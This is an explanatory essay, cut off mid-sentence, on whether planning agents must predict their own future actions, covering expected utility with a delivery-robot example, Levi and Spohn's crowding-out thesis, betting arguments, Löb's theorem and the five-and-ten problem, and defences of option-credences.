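# Whether planning agents must predict their own future actions

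## Planning, deciding and predicting one's own actions

A planning agent is a system that compares courses of action by their expected results and acts on the comparison. A person weighing two job offers is one, and so is a robot that works out a route before it moves. Most plans have several steps, so a planning agent usually chooses its current action partly to prepare for later ones. Someone buys a train ticket on Monday because she will travel on Friday, and if she doesn't travel, the ticket is wasted money. Philosophers and decision theorists have argued since at least the 1970s over whether such an agent must predict its own actions, and whether it can do so while it is still deciding. Engineers also answer both questions, often without saying so, whenever they decide what assumptions to build into a planning system about its own later steps.

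Self-prediction here means an agent's representation of what it will in fact do, as distinct from what it intends to do or ought to do. These three are easy to confuse, and much of the dispute depends on distinguishing them.

### A choice whose value depends on a later one

A delivery robot must take a parcel to the mail room by either the north corridor or the south one. The north corridor is long and safe. The south corridor is shorter, but the robot's battery is low, and halfway along, the robot will have to decide whether to stop and recharge at a charging dock or continue.

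Going north and going south are the robot's options, meaning acts it can perform now and is choosing whether to perform. The decision at the fork is its current choice, and the decision the same robot will make at the dock is a later choice.

To compare its options the robot needs two sorts of number. A utility measures how good an outcome is. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The standard way to combine them is expected utility, which Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), describes as a weighted average: take the utility an option would have in each possible state of the world, and weight it by the probability of that state. Written over outcomes, for an option *a*:

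EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, P(*o* | *a*) is the agent's credence that *o* will occur if it does *a*, and U(*o*) is the utility of *o*.

Suppose an early delivery has a utility of 10, a delivery delayed by recharging 8, a delivery by the north corridor 6, and a robot stranded with a flat battery −5. If the robot continues from the dock without recharging, its battery has a 60 per cent chance of lasting, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4. Recharging removes the risk and has a utility of 8.

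*One-Off Decisions*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the rule that an agent acting for only one step should choose the action with the highest expected utility. Our robot faces a one-step problem at the dock, and under this rule it should recharge. The rule is not enough at the fork, because going south is worth 8 if the robot will recharge at the dock and 4 if it will press on, while going north is worth 6 either way. Whether the robot should go south therefore depends on what it will do at the dock, even if its map, battery and preferences are the same.

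The robot may also be unsure what it will do. If its credence that it will press on is *q*, going south is worth 4*q* + 8(1 − *q*), or 8 − 4*q*, which is more than the 6 from going north only when *q* is below one half. Suppose the robot has a log of its last ten trips down the south corridor, and it pressed on in seven of them. If it takes 0.7 as its credence, going south is worth 5.2, so it should go north.

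Human decisions can have the same structure. In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, first presented in 1991, Rao and Georgeff (2013) work through the case of Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives. Phil can keep his House seat for certain (worth 200) or run for the Senate (300 if he wins, 100 if he loses), but first he must decide whether to commission an opinion poll. If he maximises expected value, he should commission the poll, then run for the Senate if a majority approves and stay in the House if it does not. If he follows the more cautious rule of making the worst possible outcome as good as he can, he will stay in the House whatever the poll shows. Polling is then exactly as good as not polling, because a poll is worth something to Phil only if he will act on it.

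### Models and policies

Knowing more about the building would not close the gap for the robot at the fork. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn how to act from numerical rewards), defines a model as anything an agent can use to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. A model may give every possible result with its probability, or produce one result at a time, as a throw of dice does. Either kind takes a situation and an action as input. A planning agent that works out expected results this way is a model-based planner.

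If the robot is at the fork and goes south, its model predicts that it will reach the dock with a low battery. Predicting the step after that requires another action as input. The model can't supply one because it covers corridors and batteries, not the robot's own choices, so the action has to come from something else.

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to every situation the agent may meet. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans. When its battery is high, the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one. When its battery is low, it can also go back to base and recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and a reward of −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. A complete policy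 for this robot can be as short as "search when high, recharge when low". Another is "search when high, and when low toss a coin between searching and recharging".

Sutton and Barto then define the value of a situation *under a policy* as the total reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy from then on, usually with later rewards counting for less. They explain that the rewards an agent can expect depend on what it will do, so a situation has a value only once a policy is specified. They define planning as any computation that takes a model and produces or improves a policy.

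None of this shows that the robot has to predict anything. A policy is a rule that can be read as a forecast of what the agent will do, a commitment to do it, or a recommendation. The arithmetic is the same on all three readings, but whether the result is useful to the robot at the fork depends on which reading is correct.

### What it will do, what it has planned, what would be best

Suppose the robot has a third option at the dock, a five-minute top-up. This barely delays the delivery, and the battery's chance of lasting rises from 60 to 80 per cent, so topping up is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7. Suppose also that last month the robot adopted a plan to top up whenever it passes the dock. The plan was good then because the battery was newer and a top-up made it 95 per cent likely to last, so topping up was worth 9.25. The battery has since aged, but nobody has revised the plan. The robot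 also has a separate routine that tends to suppress stops when its destination is near, which is why it pressed on in seven of its last ten trips.

| Act at the dock | Expected utility | How it stands when the robot is at the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Press on | 4 | what the robot will most likely do |
| Top up | 7 | what it has settled on doing |
| Recharge fully | 8 | what would be best to do |

If the robot values the south corridor by the best act it could take there, or by the act it plans to take, south scores higher than north and the robot goes south. It then most likely presses on, and has in effect swapped a sure 6 for a gamble worth 4. It would have done better to value the corridor by what it was actually going to do. This is the simplest argument for self-prediction. An obvious reply is that the fault lies in the routine at the dock, and that an agent able to keep to its plans would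 not need to predict its actions.

A person's plan can also differ from what she is likely to do and from what would be best for her. Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* (2016) uses an example from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, in which someone is thinking of running a marathon and has kept about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. She may resolve to do the training, but her record suggests that she will give it up. The best choice might be something else, such as running a shorter race.

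Vavova compares this runner with one who never gives up on training but can enter the marathon only by winning a place in a lottery, with a 30 per cent chance. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both runners. Vavova argues that the runners themselves should think about their chances differently, because keeping up training, however hard, is up to the runner, while nobody can decide to win a lottery. She thinks a runner who treats keeping up training as just another chance event makes a factual mistake, which can cause the failure the runner predicts.

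The robot's calculation contains both kinds of number. The 60 per cent chance that the battery lasts is like the lottery, and the 70 per cent chance that the robot presses on is like the runner's record. The formula for expected utility multiplies the two together and treats them alike. One of the points disputed below is whether an agent may treat the probability of its own later actions in the same way as the probability that its battery lasts.

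### Explicit and implicit self-prediction

The robot with the log makes an explicit self-prediction because it represents its later act as such ("I will probably press on") and uses that in its calculation. The robot could get the same number more simply by ignoring the dock and keeping a running average of how its trips turned out after each choice at the fork. Over many trips, the average for "south" would settle near 5.2, as long as the robot kept behaving the same way at the dock. Its habit of pressing on would affect this average, even though the robot would have no representation of the dock, the habit or itself. This is implicit self-prediction, in which the agent's later acts only affect some other quantity, such as an estimate of value.

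An example in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows how much the value of a state can depend on the agent's later behaviour. An agent moves about a grid of 25 squares, one of which gives a reward of 10 when the agent leaves it. If the agent moves at random, the value of that square is only 8.8, because after the reward the agent jumps to a square at the edge of the grid, where its random moves will keep bumping it into the wall and incurring a penalty.

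The explicit and the implicit robot will make the same choice at the fork until something changes. If an engineer removes the routine that suppresses stops, the explicit robot, which represents its act at the dock, can revise its forecast and go south that afternoon. The implicit robot, which relies on a running average, will keep going north until enough new trips down the south corridor have raised the average. Since it now avoids that corridor, this may take a very long time.

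The question is now practical for language-model agents as well. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in response to text. It becomes an agent when another program lets it use tools. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text and writes its next command. This may repeat hundreds of times. An agent asked to repair software may have to choose early on between a quick patch and a thorough rewrite, and the rewrite may be the better choice only if the agent will later test it properly. The agent may also write at the start that it will run the tests at the end. That sentence records a plan, and one can watch what the agent does to check whether it is also a good forecast.

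### Four answers

The longest-running part of the dispute is about the choice an agent is making right now. Hájek calls an agent's credences about which of its current options it will take "option-credences". If the robot at the fork is 55 per cent confident that it will go south, that is an option-credence. An option-credence need not be a prediction in the everyday sense. Hájek points out that one can give each of a million lottery tickets a one-in-a-million chance of winning without predicting a winner. Philosophers who object to option-credences object to an agent assigning probabilities to its options as well as to it predicting outright which one it will take.

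Isaac Levi, Wolfgang Spohn and others hold that an agent cannot rationally have credences about which option it will choose while it deliberates, or at least cannot use them. This is called the crowding-out thesis, after Levi's slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi regards any probabilities an agent might assign to its own options as useless to its deliberation.

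Hájek answers that such prediction is both permissible and useful. An agent that is still deciding is uncertain what it will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. The agent also often has better evidence about its own choice than any onlooker does.

On another view, deciding is a kind of prediction. Liu and Price (2019) explain in *Heart of DARCness* that James Joyce, following David Velleman, takes an intention to be a special sort of belief about what one will do, a belief that in an important sense justifies itself.

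According to the remaining answer, which concerns later acts, an agent can rely on its plans where it seemed to need predictions. Rao and Georgeff adopt the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that an intention is a plan to which the agent has committed itself, and which rules out conflicting options. If Phil already intends to run for the Senate, he doesn't consider staying in the House and doesn't need to estimate how likely he is to do so.

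These answers conflict less than they appear to, because the crowding-out thesis covers only the current choice. Levi agrees that an agent may assign probabilities to its own actions when it is not deliberating about them. Liu and Price, who defend a version of the thesis, illustrate the limit with a guest at a bed and breakfast. The proprietor asks him whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. He has to make a decision about today, and if he says yes and leaves the toast, she can fairly charge him for it. For tomorrow he only has to say what he expects, and he can answer as he would answer a question about somebody else.

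A follower of Levi can therefore let the robot at the fork predict what it will do at the dock, but the prediction must be conditional on its choice at the fork. The robot can press on at the dock only if it goes south, so an unconditional credence of 0.4 that it will press on would commit it to a credence of at least 0.4 that it will go south, which the thesis forbids. Hájek uses cases of this sort to object that a ban on credences about one's options also rules out credences about anything one believes to be connected to them. But the robot's calculation needs only a credence of 0.7 that it will press on, conditional on going south, and this leaves open which way it will go. A defender of the thesis does have to treat conditional credences as basic, because the usual definition derives them from unconditional ones. Hájek also favours treating them as basic, for separate reasons.

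Once the robot has gone south and reached the dock, the later choice becomes its current one. On Levi's view, the robot must then set the 0.7 aside and decide.

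## The thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction

The robot's log is as good a record at the dock as it was at the fork a few minutes earlier. If the robot could use the log at the fork to put the chance of pressing on at 0.7, a defender of the crowding-out thesis has to explain why it may not do the same at the dock. Defenders have given several explanations, and the claims they defend differ in strength.

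### What the thesis rules out

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, stated the thesis as a principle about decision models, which are mathematical descriptions of an agent's beliefs, preferences and choices. The principle is that a good model assigns no probabilities to the agent's acts, where an act is anything the model treats as wholly under the agent's control. Spohn gives the example of a person who says he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. Spohn thinks this person is really talking about his circumstances, namely that the weather is unlikely to be warm enough and that nobody is likely to pay him 1,000 marks to do it. In Spohn's view, the remark is out of place once the person has to decide whether to wear shorts.

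Hájek objects that the ban extends to events that depend on the agent's act, but Spohn had already accepted this consequence. The robot might have a credence of 0.5 that it will be late if it goes south and 0.1 if it goes north. An overall credence of 0.3 that it will be late would then imply a credence of 0.5 that it will go south, so Spohn excludes the 0.3 as well.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), divided the thesis into a weak and a strong version, and Levi restated both in his reply. On Levi's weak thesis, an agent must regard each of its options as a serious possibility: nothing it is certain of may rule the option out. On his strong thesis, it must also assign no probability to taking any particular option. The robot at the fork violates the weak thesis if it is certain that it will go north, and the strong thesis if it is only 55 per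 cent confident. Under either thesis, it can be certain that it will go one way or the other, because that only means it has a choice to make.

Rabinowicz had worded the weak version as a ban on probabilities of 0 and 1. Levi objects that a probability of 0 is not the same as impossibility. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability that the proportion of heads fails to settle at one half is 0, but that outcome is still possible. An option could likewise have probability 0 and still be open.

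A milder claim is that an agent may have option-credences but cannot use them. Levi calls them useless but wrote in 2007 that having them is not incoherent. Huw Price moved towards this view too. According to Hájek, Price suggested in a 2015 talk that a deliberating agent may have "muted" option-credences, which don't guide its decision as other credences do.

Itzhak Gilboa's version is about knowledge, so it is closer to the weak thesis. In *Can Free Choice Be Known?* he discusses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Some theorists have argued that two identical rational players should cooperate. Gilboa thinks the example points to a possible inconsistency in the usual formal accounts of knowledge and decision, and he warns theorists not to assume that an agent knows its own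 choice.

If the weak thesis is true, some of game theory needs rewording. Game theorists often assume that all the players are rational, that all of them know this, that all know that all know it, and so on. Each player then knows that he is rational, so if he can work out the rational act, he knows what he will do. Rabinowicz thinks it is usually enough to assume only that each player believes the *others* are rational and believes that they think the same way about everyone else. Levi argues that the thesis also counts against Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which assigns probabilities to both acts and events.

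### Whether option-credences have any use

Spohn's simplest argument is that an agent needs to know how good each option is in order to choose, and this depends on what would follow from the option and how good that would be. It doesn't depend on the probability that the agent will take the option. Spohn concludes that a model of choice should leave that probability out, since nobody could discover it from the agent's choices or preferences.

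The robot's calculation at the fork fits this account. The robot used the chance that its battery would last and the chance that it would press on if it went south, but not the chance that it would go south. Even James Joyce, who allows option-credences, agrees that an agent must not reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this".

Rabinowicz replies that Spohn has to show that option-credences do harm. An agent may have formed one yesterday on good evidence, and starting to deliberate today doesn't undermine that evidence, so it is hard to see why the agent should give up the credence. He adds that option-credences might be useful after all, for instance in deciding which options deserve much thought. Spohn answered him privately that such uses belong to a theory of how deliberation proceeds, not to decision theory. This reply protects the principle as a rule for building models,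 but it leaves open whether agents actually have option-credences. Hájek makes a similar point by quoting Edward Elliott, who notes that standard decision theory has no use for an agent's preferences between events outside its control, though people plainly have such preferences.

### Betting on one's own choice

Spohn and Levi also argue from betting. Decision theorists often measure an agent's credence by the bets it will accept. Suppose a bet pays $10 if it rains. If an agent is equally willing to buy or sell the bet for $7, the agent's betting rate for rain is 7/10, and these theorists take its credence in rain to be 0.7.

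Spohn argues that an agent has no betting rate for its own acts. At the fork, going north is worth 6 to the robot and going south is worth 5.2. Suppose someone offers the robot a bet that costs 2 and pays 3 if it goes south. Going south with the bet is worth 5.2 + 1 = 6.2, so the robot should take the bet and go south. If the bet instead costs 1 and pays 1.5, the ratio of price to prize is the same, but going south with the bet is worth only 5.7, so the robot should refuse. Because the robot's answer depends on the net gain, it can't be expressed as a betting rate, which is a ratio of price to prize.

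Rabinowicz objects that the robot should take the first bet only if it is sure that it would then go south, and the weak thesis rules out that certainty. He repairs the argument by claiming instead that merely offering the bet makes the robot more likely to go south, and so changes the credence the bet was supposed to measure. But a bet on what the robot will do next week would also change the credence it was meant to measure, and few defenders of the thesis want to rule out predictions of later acts. They can reply that an agent could forget a bet on a later act before acting, but has no time to forget a bet on the current choice. Rabinowicz finds this reply convincing "as far as it goes", and blames the practice of equating credences with betting rates.

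Levi's argument uses a bet on the option the agent prefers. Suppose the bet pays 10 if the robot goes north. The robot now chooses a corridor and whether to bet at the same time, so it has four options:

| Price of the bet | North, with bet | North, no bet | South, with bet | South, no bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 6 | −3.8 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | −4.8 | 5.2 |
| 11 | 5 | 6 | −5.8 | 5.2 |

The argument then runs as follows:

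1. At any price up to 10, going north with the bet is at least as good as every other option.
2. The highest price the robot should pay is therefore 10, and its betting rate for going north is 10/10, or 1.
3. If its credence equals its betting rate, the robot is certain that it will go north.
4. By the weak thesis, going south is then no longer one of its options.

The preference for north can be as slight as one likes, and the rate is still 1.

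Rabinowicz replies that the robot has accepted only the package of betting and going north. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, yet unwilling to accelerate if he has any doubt that he will change lanes. Similarly, a robot that is 90 per cent confident of going north should refuse to pay 10 for the bet alone, since its expected net value is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. Rabinowicz holds that only the bet on its own can reveal a credence.

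Levi answers that this changes the case. If "go north and bet" is an option, the robot is certain that it will do both if it chooses both, so it can't share the motorist's doubt. A bet stands alone only when the agent offered it can't choose between north and south. Such an agent may well have a credence about which way it will go, but it isn't deliberating.

Rabinowicz also asks what happens if the robot likes both corridors equally. The same reasoning seems to give each corridor a betting rate of 1, which is impossible. Levi replies that the reasoning fixes the rate only for "north or south", and that no rational agent would pay the full prize for both bets. This reply does not fully answer the objection, because Rabinowicz had supposed that the agent could take either bet but not both.

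Rabinowicz and Levi disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Rabinowicz accepts that if all credences were betting rates, a deliberating agent would have no credences about its options. Levi accepts that his argument assumes that credences fix betting rates. They disagree about whether a credence can exist, and matter, apart from the bets it would support. Hájek gives a clear case of a credence that doesn't match a betting rate. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying about it.

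Rabinowicz also describes a deal that would not interfere in this way. The agent agrees to trade a bet that pays 10, at a price *C*, with no idea whether it will have to buy or sell. If its credence in winning is *p*, buying is worth 10*p* − *C* and selling is worth *C* − 10*p*. An agent that judges the deal by the worse of the two accepts only if *C* = 10*p*. The price it accepts therefore reveals its credence, and the deal gives it no reason to favour either act. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty is very rare. The rule for judging the deal is also controversial, and under Levi's own rule the agent would refuse the deal.

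### An agent with nothing left to rule out

Levi grants that an agent could coherently regard itself as having only one option. His complaint is that principles of rational choice would then have no work to do, because they are supposed, at least sometimes, to reject something the agent could have chosen. Hájek sets out this argument from vacuity in steps, which in shortened form are these:

1. In some choices, the principles of rational choice reject an available option.
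2. Suppose that a rational agent facing such a choice has option-credences.
3. The agent must be certain that it will choose rationally.
4. The options that the principles reject are therefore not serious possibilities for it.
5. By the weak thesis, an option that is not a serious possibility is not available.
6. The principles therefore reject no available option, which contradicts the first step.

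Hájek denies the third step. Whether an agent is rational is a matter of fact, and the agent may have poor evidence about it. Even an agent that is sure it is rational now may doubt that it will still be rational when it chooses. Levi is partly protected from this objection because he derives the third step from the betting argument instead of assuming it. But the argument from vacuity is then no stronger than the link between credences and betting rates.

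The step from the third claim to the fourth looks even weaker. An agent may be certain that it will pick the best option without yet knowing which option is best. The robot is in this position until it has finished its calculations. Hájek replies that if Levi has in mind an ideal agent that sees the answer at once, then that agent never deliberates, because its rationality has crowded out its deliberation.

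Hájek's other main objection is to the fifth step, which depends on what "available" means. He is certain that he won't order a shot of petrol with his dinner, but he is able to order one. Levi counts an option as available only if the agent has not yet ruled it out. Rabinowicz calls this restriction controversial and mentions a milder one, under which an act stops being an option if the agent believes it wouldn't perform the act even after serious thought. Under the milder restriction, the robot could be sure that it will go north and still have south as an option, provided it thinks that further reflection might change its mind.

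### Whether an agent has evidence about its own choice

Price has argued for the thesis without mentioning bets. In Hájek's reconstruction of the argument, a deliberating agent has no evidence about how it will choose, and credences should reflect evidence, so the agent should have no credence about its choice. Price draws on the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who held that a person's present decision can be evidence about the past for other people, but not for the person making it.

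Hájek thinks the first premise is false, because people know how they and others like them have chosen before. They can also notice a slight leaning in themselves that nobody else can detect. He also doesn't think that a lack of evidence would always rule out a credence. Someone in the middle of a maze, with no reason to favour left or right, might reasonably give each a probability of one half.

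A weaker premise is that the agent's evidence does not settle its decision. Fernandes's *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* compares three accounts that use this gap between evidence and decision to explain why people feel free when they deliberate. This premise is easier to believe, but it doesn't establish the thesis, because evidence that doesn't settle a question usually still leaves the agent with a credence between 0 and 1.

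Vavova accepts that the evidence exists and asks how a deliberating agent should use it. She thinks a smoker should treat the low success rate of people who try to quit as a sign that quitting is hard, and so find support and avoid quitting during a stressful month. But the smoker, like the marathon runner, should not treat the rate like the odds in a lottery. She sketches two ways to put this in numbers. The smoker could have a lower credence in failing than the statistics suggest, or keep the statistical figure but be less sure that it is right. Either way the smoker has an option-credence, which is why Vavova says only that deliberation "complicates" prediction.

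Price also argues that an agent's authority to decide what it will do "trumps" any forecast of the act, which leaves the forecast without justification. Hájek replies that if the agent has the better information, it is the onlookers who should give up their credences. A defender of Price can answer that an agent knows what it will do by deciding, not by having more evidence than the onlookers.

### From "what will I do?" to "what shall I do?"

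Liu and Price develop that answer from Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. If someone asks a woman whether she believes it is raining, she looks out of the window rather than searching her mind for signs of a belief. Philosophers call this transparency, because she looks through the question about herself to a question about the world. Moran holds that she answers the question "What am I going to do now?" in the same way, by considering what it would be good to do, and that once she has decided, she knows what she is going to do.

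Liu and Price draw their version of the crowding-out thesis from this. While an agent deliberates, "what will I do?" becomes "what shall I do?", and there is no separate question to settle by evidence. They return to the guest at the bed and breakfast, whose forecasts about the next day's toast have been wrong all week. The exasperated proprietor asks the guest whether he will have toast today, and also whether he *expects* to order it. The second question sounds odd because, for someone who is deciding, it only repeats the first.

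The oddity has less ambitious explanations. The guest may be unable to think about both questions at once, answering the first may make the second pointless, or his expectation may be changing too fast to be worth reporting. Liu and Price class these as practical obstacles, and a phone that forecast his breakfasts would overcome at least the first obstacle. They think transparency is a more basic obstacle, which the phone would not remove. The phone doesn't share responsibility for the guest's decision, so it is not part of the agent that decides.

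Liu and Price concede a good deal in this defence. They allow a deliberating agent to keep a record of the credence it had before, and to have a credence that comes from tentative deliberation, such as "I'm leaning towards toast". They exclude only a credence that the agent bases, while deciding, on evidence about itself. They add that anyone who counts the guest and his phone together as one agent may reject even this exclusion.

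Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, gives what looks like a direct counterexample. A woman is trying to decide whether to adopt a child. Her closest friend is sure that she will, and she trusts the friend enough to be sure of it too. She has not yet decided, because she does not yet see her reasons the way her friend expects her to. As she slowly comes to see them that way, she does not need to suspend the prediction, and her trust in her friend can only grow.

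Hieronymi agrees with Moran that whether the woman will adopt and whether to adopt are different questions. Evidence bears on the first, and the merits of adopting bear on the second. However certain she is that she will adopt, she still has to settle whether to. But Hieronymi denies that the woman must leave one point of view to take up the other. If that is right, the weak thesis is doubtful too, because the woman is certain of her choice while she is still making it.

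A defender of the thesis can say that anyone who is certain of the future must regard it as closed, and that nobody can sensibly deliberate about a closed future. Hieronymi answers by separating certainty from what she calls imperviousness. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30 per cent chance of a fatal illness, which no decision of theirs can change, so they have nothing to decide even though the outcome is uncertain. The adoption is certain but still depends on the woman's decision. An agent needs to believe that the outcome depends on its decision, and it can believe this while being sure how it will decide. Levi could still insist that the woman has only one option in his sense of the word, but it would be odd to tell her that she has nothing to decide.

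### The five-and-ten problem

Logic provides a different sort of support for the weak thesis. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-Reference and the Acyclicity of Rational Choice*, draws an analogy between certain paradoxes of decision and paradoxes of self-reference, such as sentences that deny their own truth. Amanda Askell gives a simple case in her blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* Bob always does the opposite of what he hears he will do. No machine can tell Bob its forecast and be right, however much information it has about him, and Bob can't use an accurate forecast of his own act. Askell concludes that some agents are impossible to predict in some situations. This conclusion is much weaker than the crowding-out thesis, since most agents are not like Bob.

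The five-and-ten problem needs no contrariness. Researchers who study agents that reason about their own programs use it to show how an agent can go wrong by proving what it will do. The agent is a program that knows its own code. In front of it are a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note, and it may take one. It has a list of statements of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". It looks for a proof of each in turn, and when it finds one, it takes the note with the higher figure. Suppose the first statement on its list is this one:

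*P*: if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0.

*P* seems plainly false, yet the agent can prove it. The proof relies on ordinary logic, in which "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.

1. Suppose that *P* has a proof.
2. The agent will find the proof and, since 5 is more than 0, take the five.
3. It then gets 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
4. It doesn't take the ten, so "if I take the ten, I get 0" is true as well, because its first part is false.
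5. So if *P* has a proof, *P* is true.

The agent knows its own code, so it can go through these steps and prove the statement in step 5. Löb's theorem then applies. If a proof system that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", it can prove *P*. The agent therefore finds a proof of *P* and takes the five. It has made no logical error. *P* is true, but only because the agent never takes the ten. The order of the list matters, since an agent that started with the correct comparison would have taken the ten.

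One repair is to add a rule, applied before anything else, that the agent immediately takes any note it proves it will not take. If it proved that it won't take the ten, it would take the ten, and its proof system would have proved something false. If the system proves only truths, there can be no such proof. It follows that the agent can't prove *P* either. It can easily prove that it gets 10 if it takes the ten, and *P* implies that it gets 0 if it takes the ten, so a proof of *P* would give it a proof that it won't take the ten. The same reasoning removes every other wrong comparison from the list, so the agent is left with the right one and takes the ten.

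The repaired agent conforms to something very like Levi's weak thesis, since it can't rule out either note before it chooses. An outsider who assumes that the agent's proof system is sound can prove that the agent will take the ten, but the agent can't prove this in its own system. The example gives no such support to the strong thesis, because the rule blocks proofs but doesn't restrict the agent's probabilities. An agent that was 90 per cent confident of taking the ten would not derive anything absurd about the five.

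Even the support for the weak thesis depends on how the agent represents the option it will not take. The problem at step 4 arises because the agent treats "if I take the ten, I get 0" as a guide to what taking the ten would bring, when the statement is true only because the agent doesn't take it. An agent that calculates conditional probabilities in the usual way, by dividing by the probability of the act, has a similar problem, because an act it is certain not to perform has probability zero. Hieronymi's woman has neither problem, since she is certain that she will adopt but can still think sensibly about what her life would be like if she did not.

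## The case for holding probabilities about one's own options

Hájek, Rabinowicz and James Joyce answer the arguments for the crowding-out thesis. They also hold that option-credences have a role in deliberation and that an agent would lose something by giving them up. They mainly oppose the strong thesis, which rules out these credences entirely.

### What a ban would cost

At noon a diner thinks it 50 per cent likely that she will order red wine that evening. Defenders of the thesis allow this, because she isn't deliberating yet. At seven she opens the wine list and starts to deliberate, and on the strong thesis she must then have no credence about the red. A few minutes later she has made up her mind and has a credence again, now close to 1. Hájek objects that she learned nothing at seven that could justify the loss. On the standard Bayesian account, an agent changes its credences only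 when it gets evidence, and it does so by conditionalization. If it learns *E*, its new credence in any claim *X* is its old credence in *X* given *E*:

P_new(*X*) = P(*X* | *E*)

No evidence can turn a credence of 0.5 into no credence at all by this rule.

Rabinowicz considers whether one part of the mind might keep track of credences while another makes choices, without access to the diner's credence about the wine. That would explain how she could lose the credence, as a chooser, without any new evidence. But he sees no reason why the choosing part should lack access to the credence if it does no harm.

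The ban also conflicts with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, which requires an agent's credence now to equal the average of the credences it expects to have later. If a woman thinks tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to leave her 90 or 30 per cent confident of rain, she should be 60 per cent confident today. The diner can't apply the principle to the wine, because she knows at noon that she will be deliberating at seven, and on the strong thesis she expects to have no credence then to average.

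A gap about an act also spreads to whatever the agent connects with the act. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, when he believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any credence that she will worry would also be his credence that he will go to Iraq, so he may not have one. The connection doesn't have to be certain, as the robot's credence about being late showed. For an act *A* and an event *E* that depends on it, Rabinowicz gives the formula

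P(*A*) = [P(*E*) − P(*E* | not-*A*)] / [P(*E* | *A*) − P(*E* | not-*A*)]

The three credences on the right therefore fix the agent's credence that it will do *A*.

Another of Hájek's examples raises a harder problem for planning agents. His local pub sells two pizzas for the price of one on Tuesdays, and this Tuesday he is choosing between pizza and Chinese food. He expects to make the same choice next Tuesday because his reasons will be the same. Defenders of the thesis say that an agent may predict its later choices, but not the one it is making now. Yet if he has a credence about next Tuesday's dinner, he must have the same credence about tonight's. He can still be sure that if he has pizza tonight, he will have it next week. That is enough to compare tonight's options, but not to tell a friend how likely he is to be at the pub next week.

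Some of the evidence for option-credences is that people seem to have them. Suppose someone has spent weeks choosing between jobs at two universities, and one raises its offer by $10,000. Hájek finds it natural for her to think that she is now more likely to take that job, though she hasn't decided. A defender of the strong thesis has to say that only the job's appeal to her has increased.

### Gaps that open whenever beliefs take time to change

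Liu and Price reply that gaps like these are ordinary. Until lunch, Miss Marple is 75 per cent confident that the butler is the murderer. At lunch she finds new evidence, and she is still working out what it means. It would be misleading to say she is 75 per cent confident now, but she has no new figure yet. Similarly, an airport arrivals board has no current reading while its flaps are turning.

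Hájek's other objections then apply to Marple too. If she knew before lunch that she would spend the afternoon thinking, she expected to have no credence at three o'clock, which violates the Reflection principle. If she believes that a guilty butler would probably kill again, she also has no settled credence about a further murder. Liu and Price conclude that anyone who reads the Bayesian rules this strictly must object to every thinker who needs time to think.

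This is a good answer to the charge that credence gaps are intolerable, but a much weaker reason to think that deliberation must produce them. Marple's gap arose because she learned something at lunch, whereas the diner only opened the wine list. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference and explain it with their argument from transparency, so the comparison with Marple can't replace that argument.

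Whether slow thinking leaves gaps in an agent's probabilities for its own options also depends on how the agent works. Liu and Price imagine two machines that choose by chance. One tosses a coin inside itself and can estimate how the coin will land while it is still in the air. The other has to unplug its whole processor and toss that, so it can't estimate anything until the processor is back in place. People could resemble either machine.

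Even someone in Marple's position may need a probability before she has finished reasoning. If the butler tries to leave at three o'clock, she has to act on some estimate of his guilt. Likewise, the woman with two job offers may have to decide this week whether to renew the lease on her flat, and the right answer depends on how likely she is to move. A defender of the thesis can say that she stops deliberating about the job while she deals with the lease. But then she is deliberating only while she weighs the jobs, and the ban applies much less often than it seemed to.

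### Where option-credences enter the calculation

Spohn's argument that decision theory has no use for option-credences, the probabilities agents assign to their own options, is hard to reconcile with some existing theories. Rabinowicz gives the example of Robert Aumann's argument for correlated equilibrium, a solution in game theory. Aumann assumed that all players start with the same probabilities for every combination of their actions. Adding up the probabilities of the combinations that include a player's own act gives the probability of that act, so each player has option-credences. Rabinowicz doesn't know whether Aumann's result would hold without them.

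Causal decision theory, which judges an option by what it would bring about, supplies another example. Its rival, evidential decision theory, judges an option by how good a sign it would be. Gallow (2021), in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, separates the two with a choice between a left-hand and a right-hand box. Yesterday a very reliable predictor put $100 in both boxes if it expected the agent to take the left one, and $10 in both if it expected the right one. An evidential theorist takes the left box, because doing so is a sign that the boxes hold $100. A causal theorist sees nothing to choose between them, since the two boxes have the same contents whichever one she takes. If C is her credence and the predictor is never wrong, the causal values are

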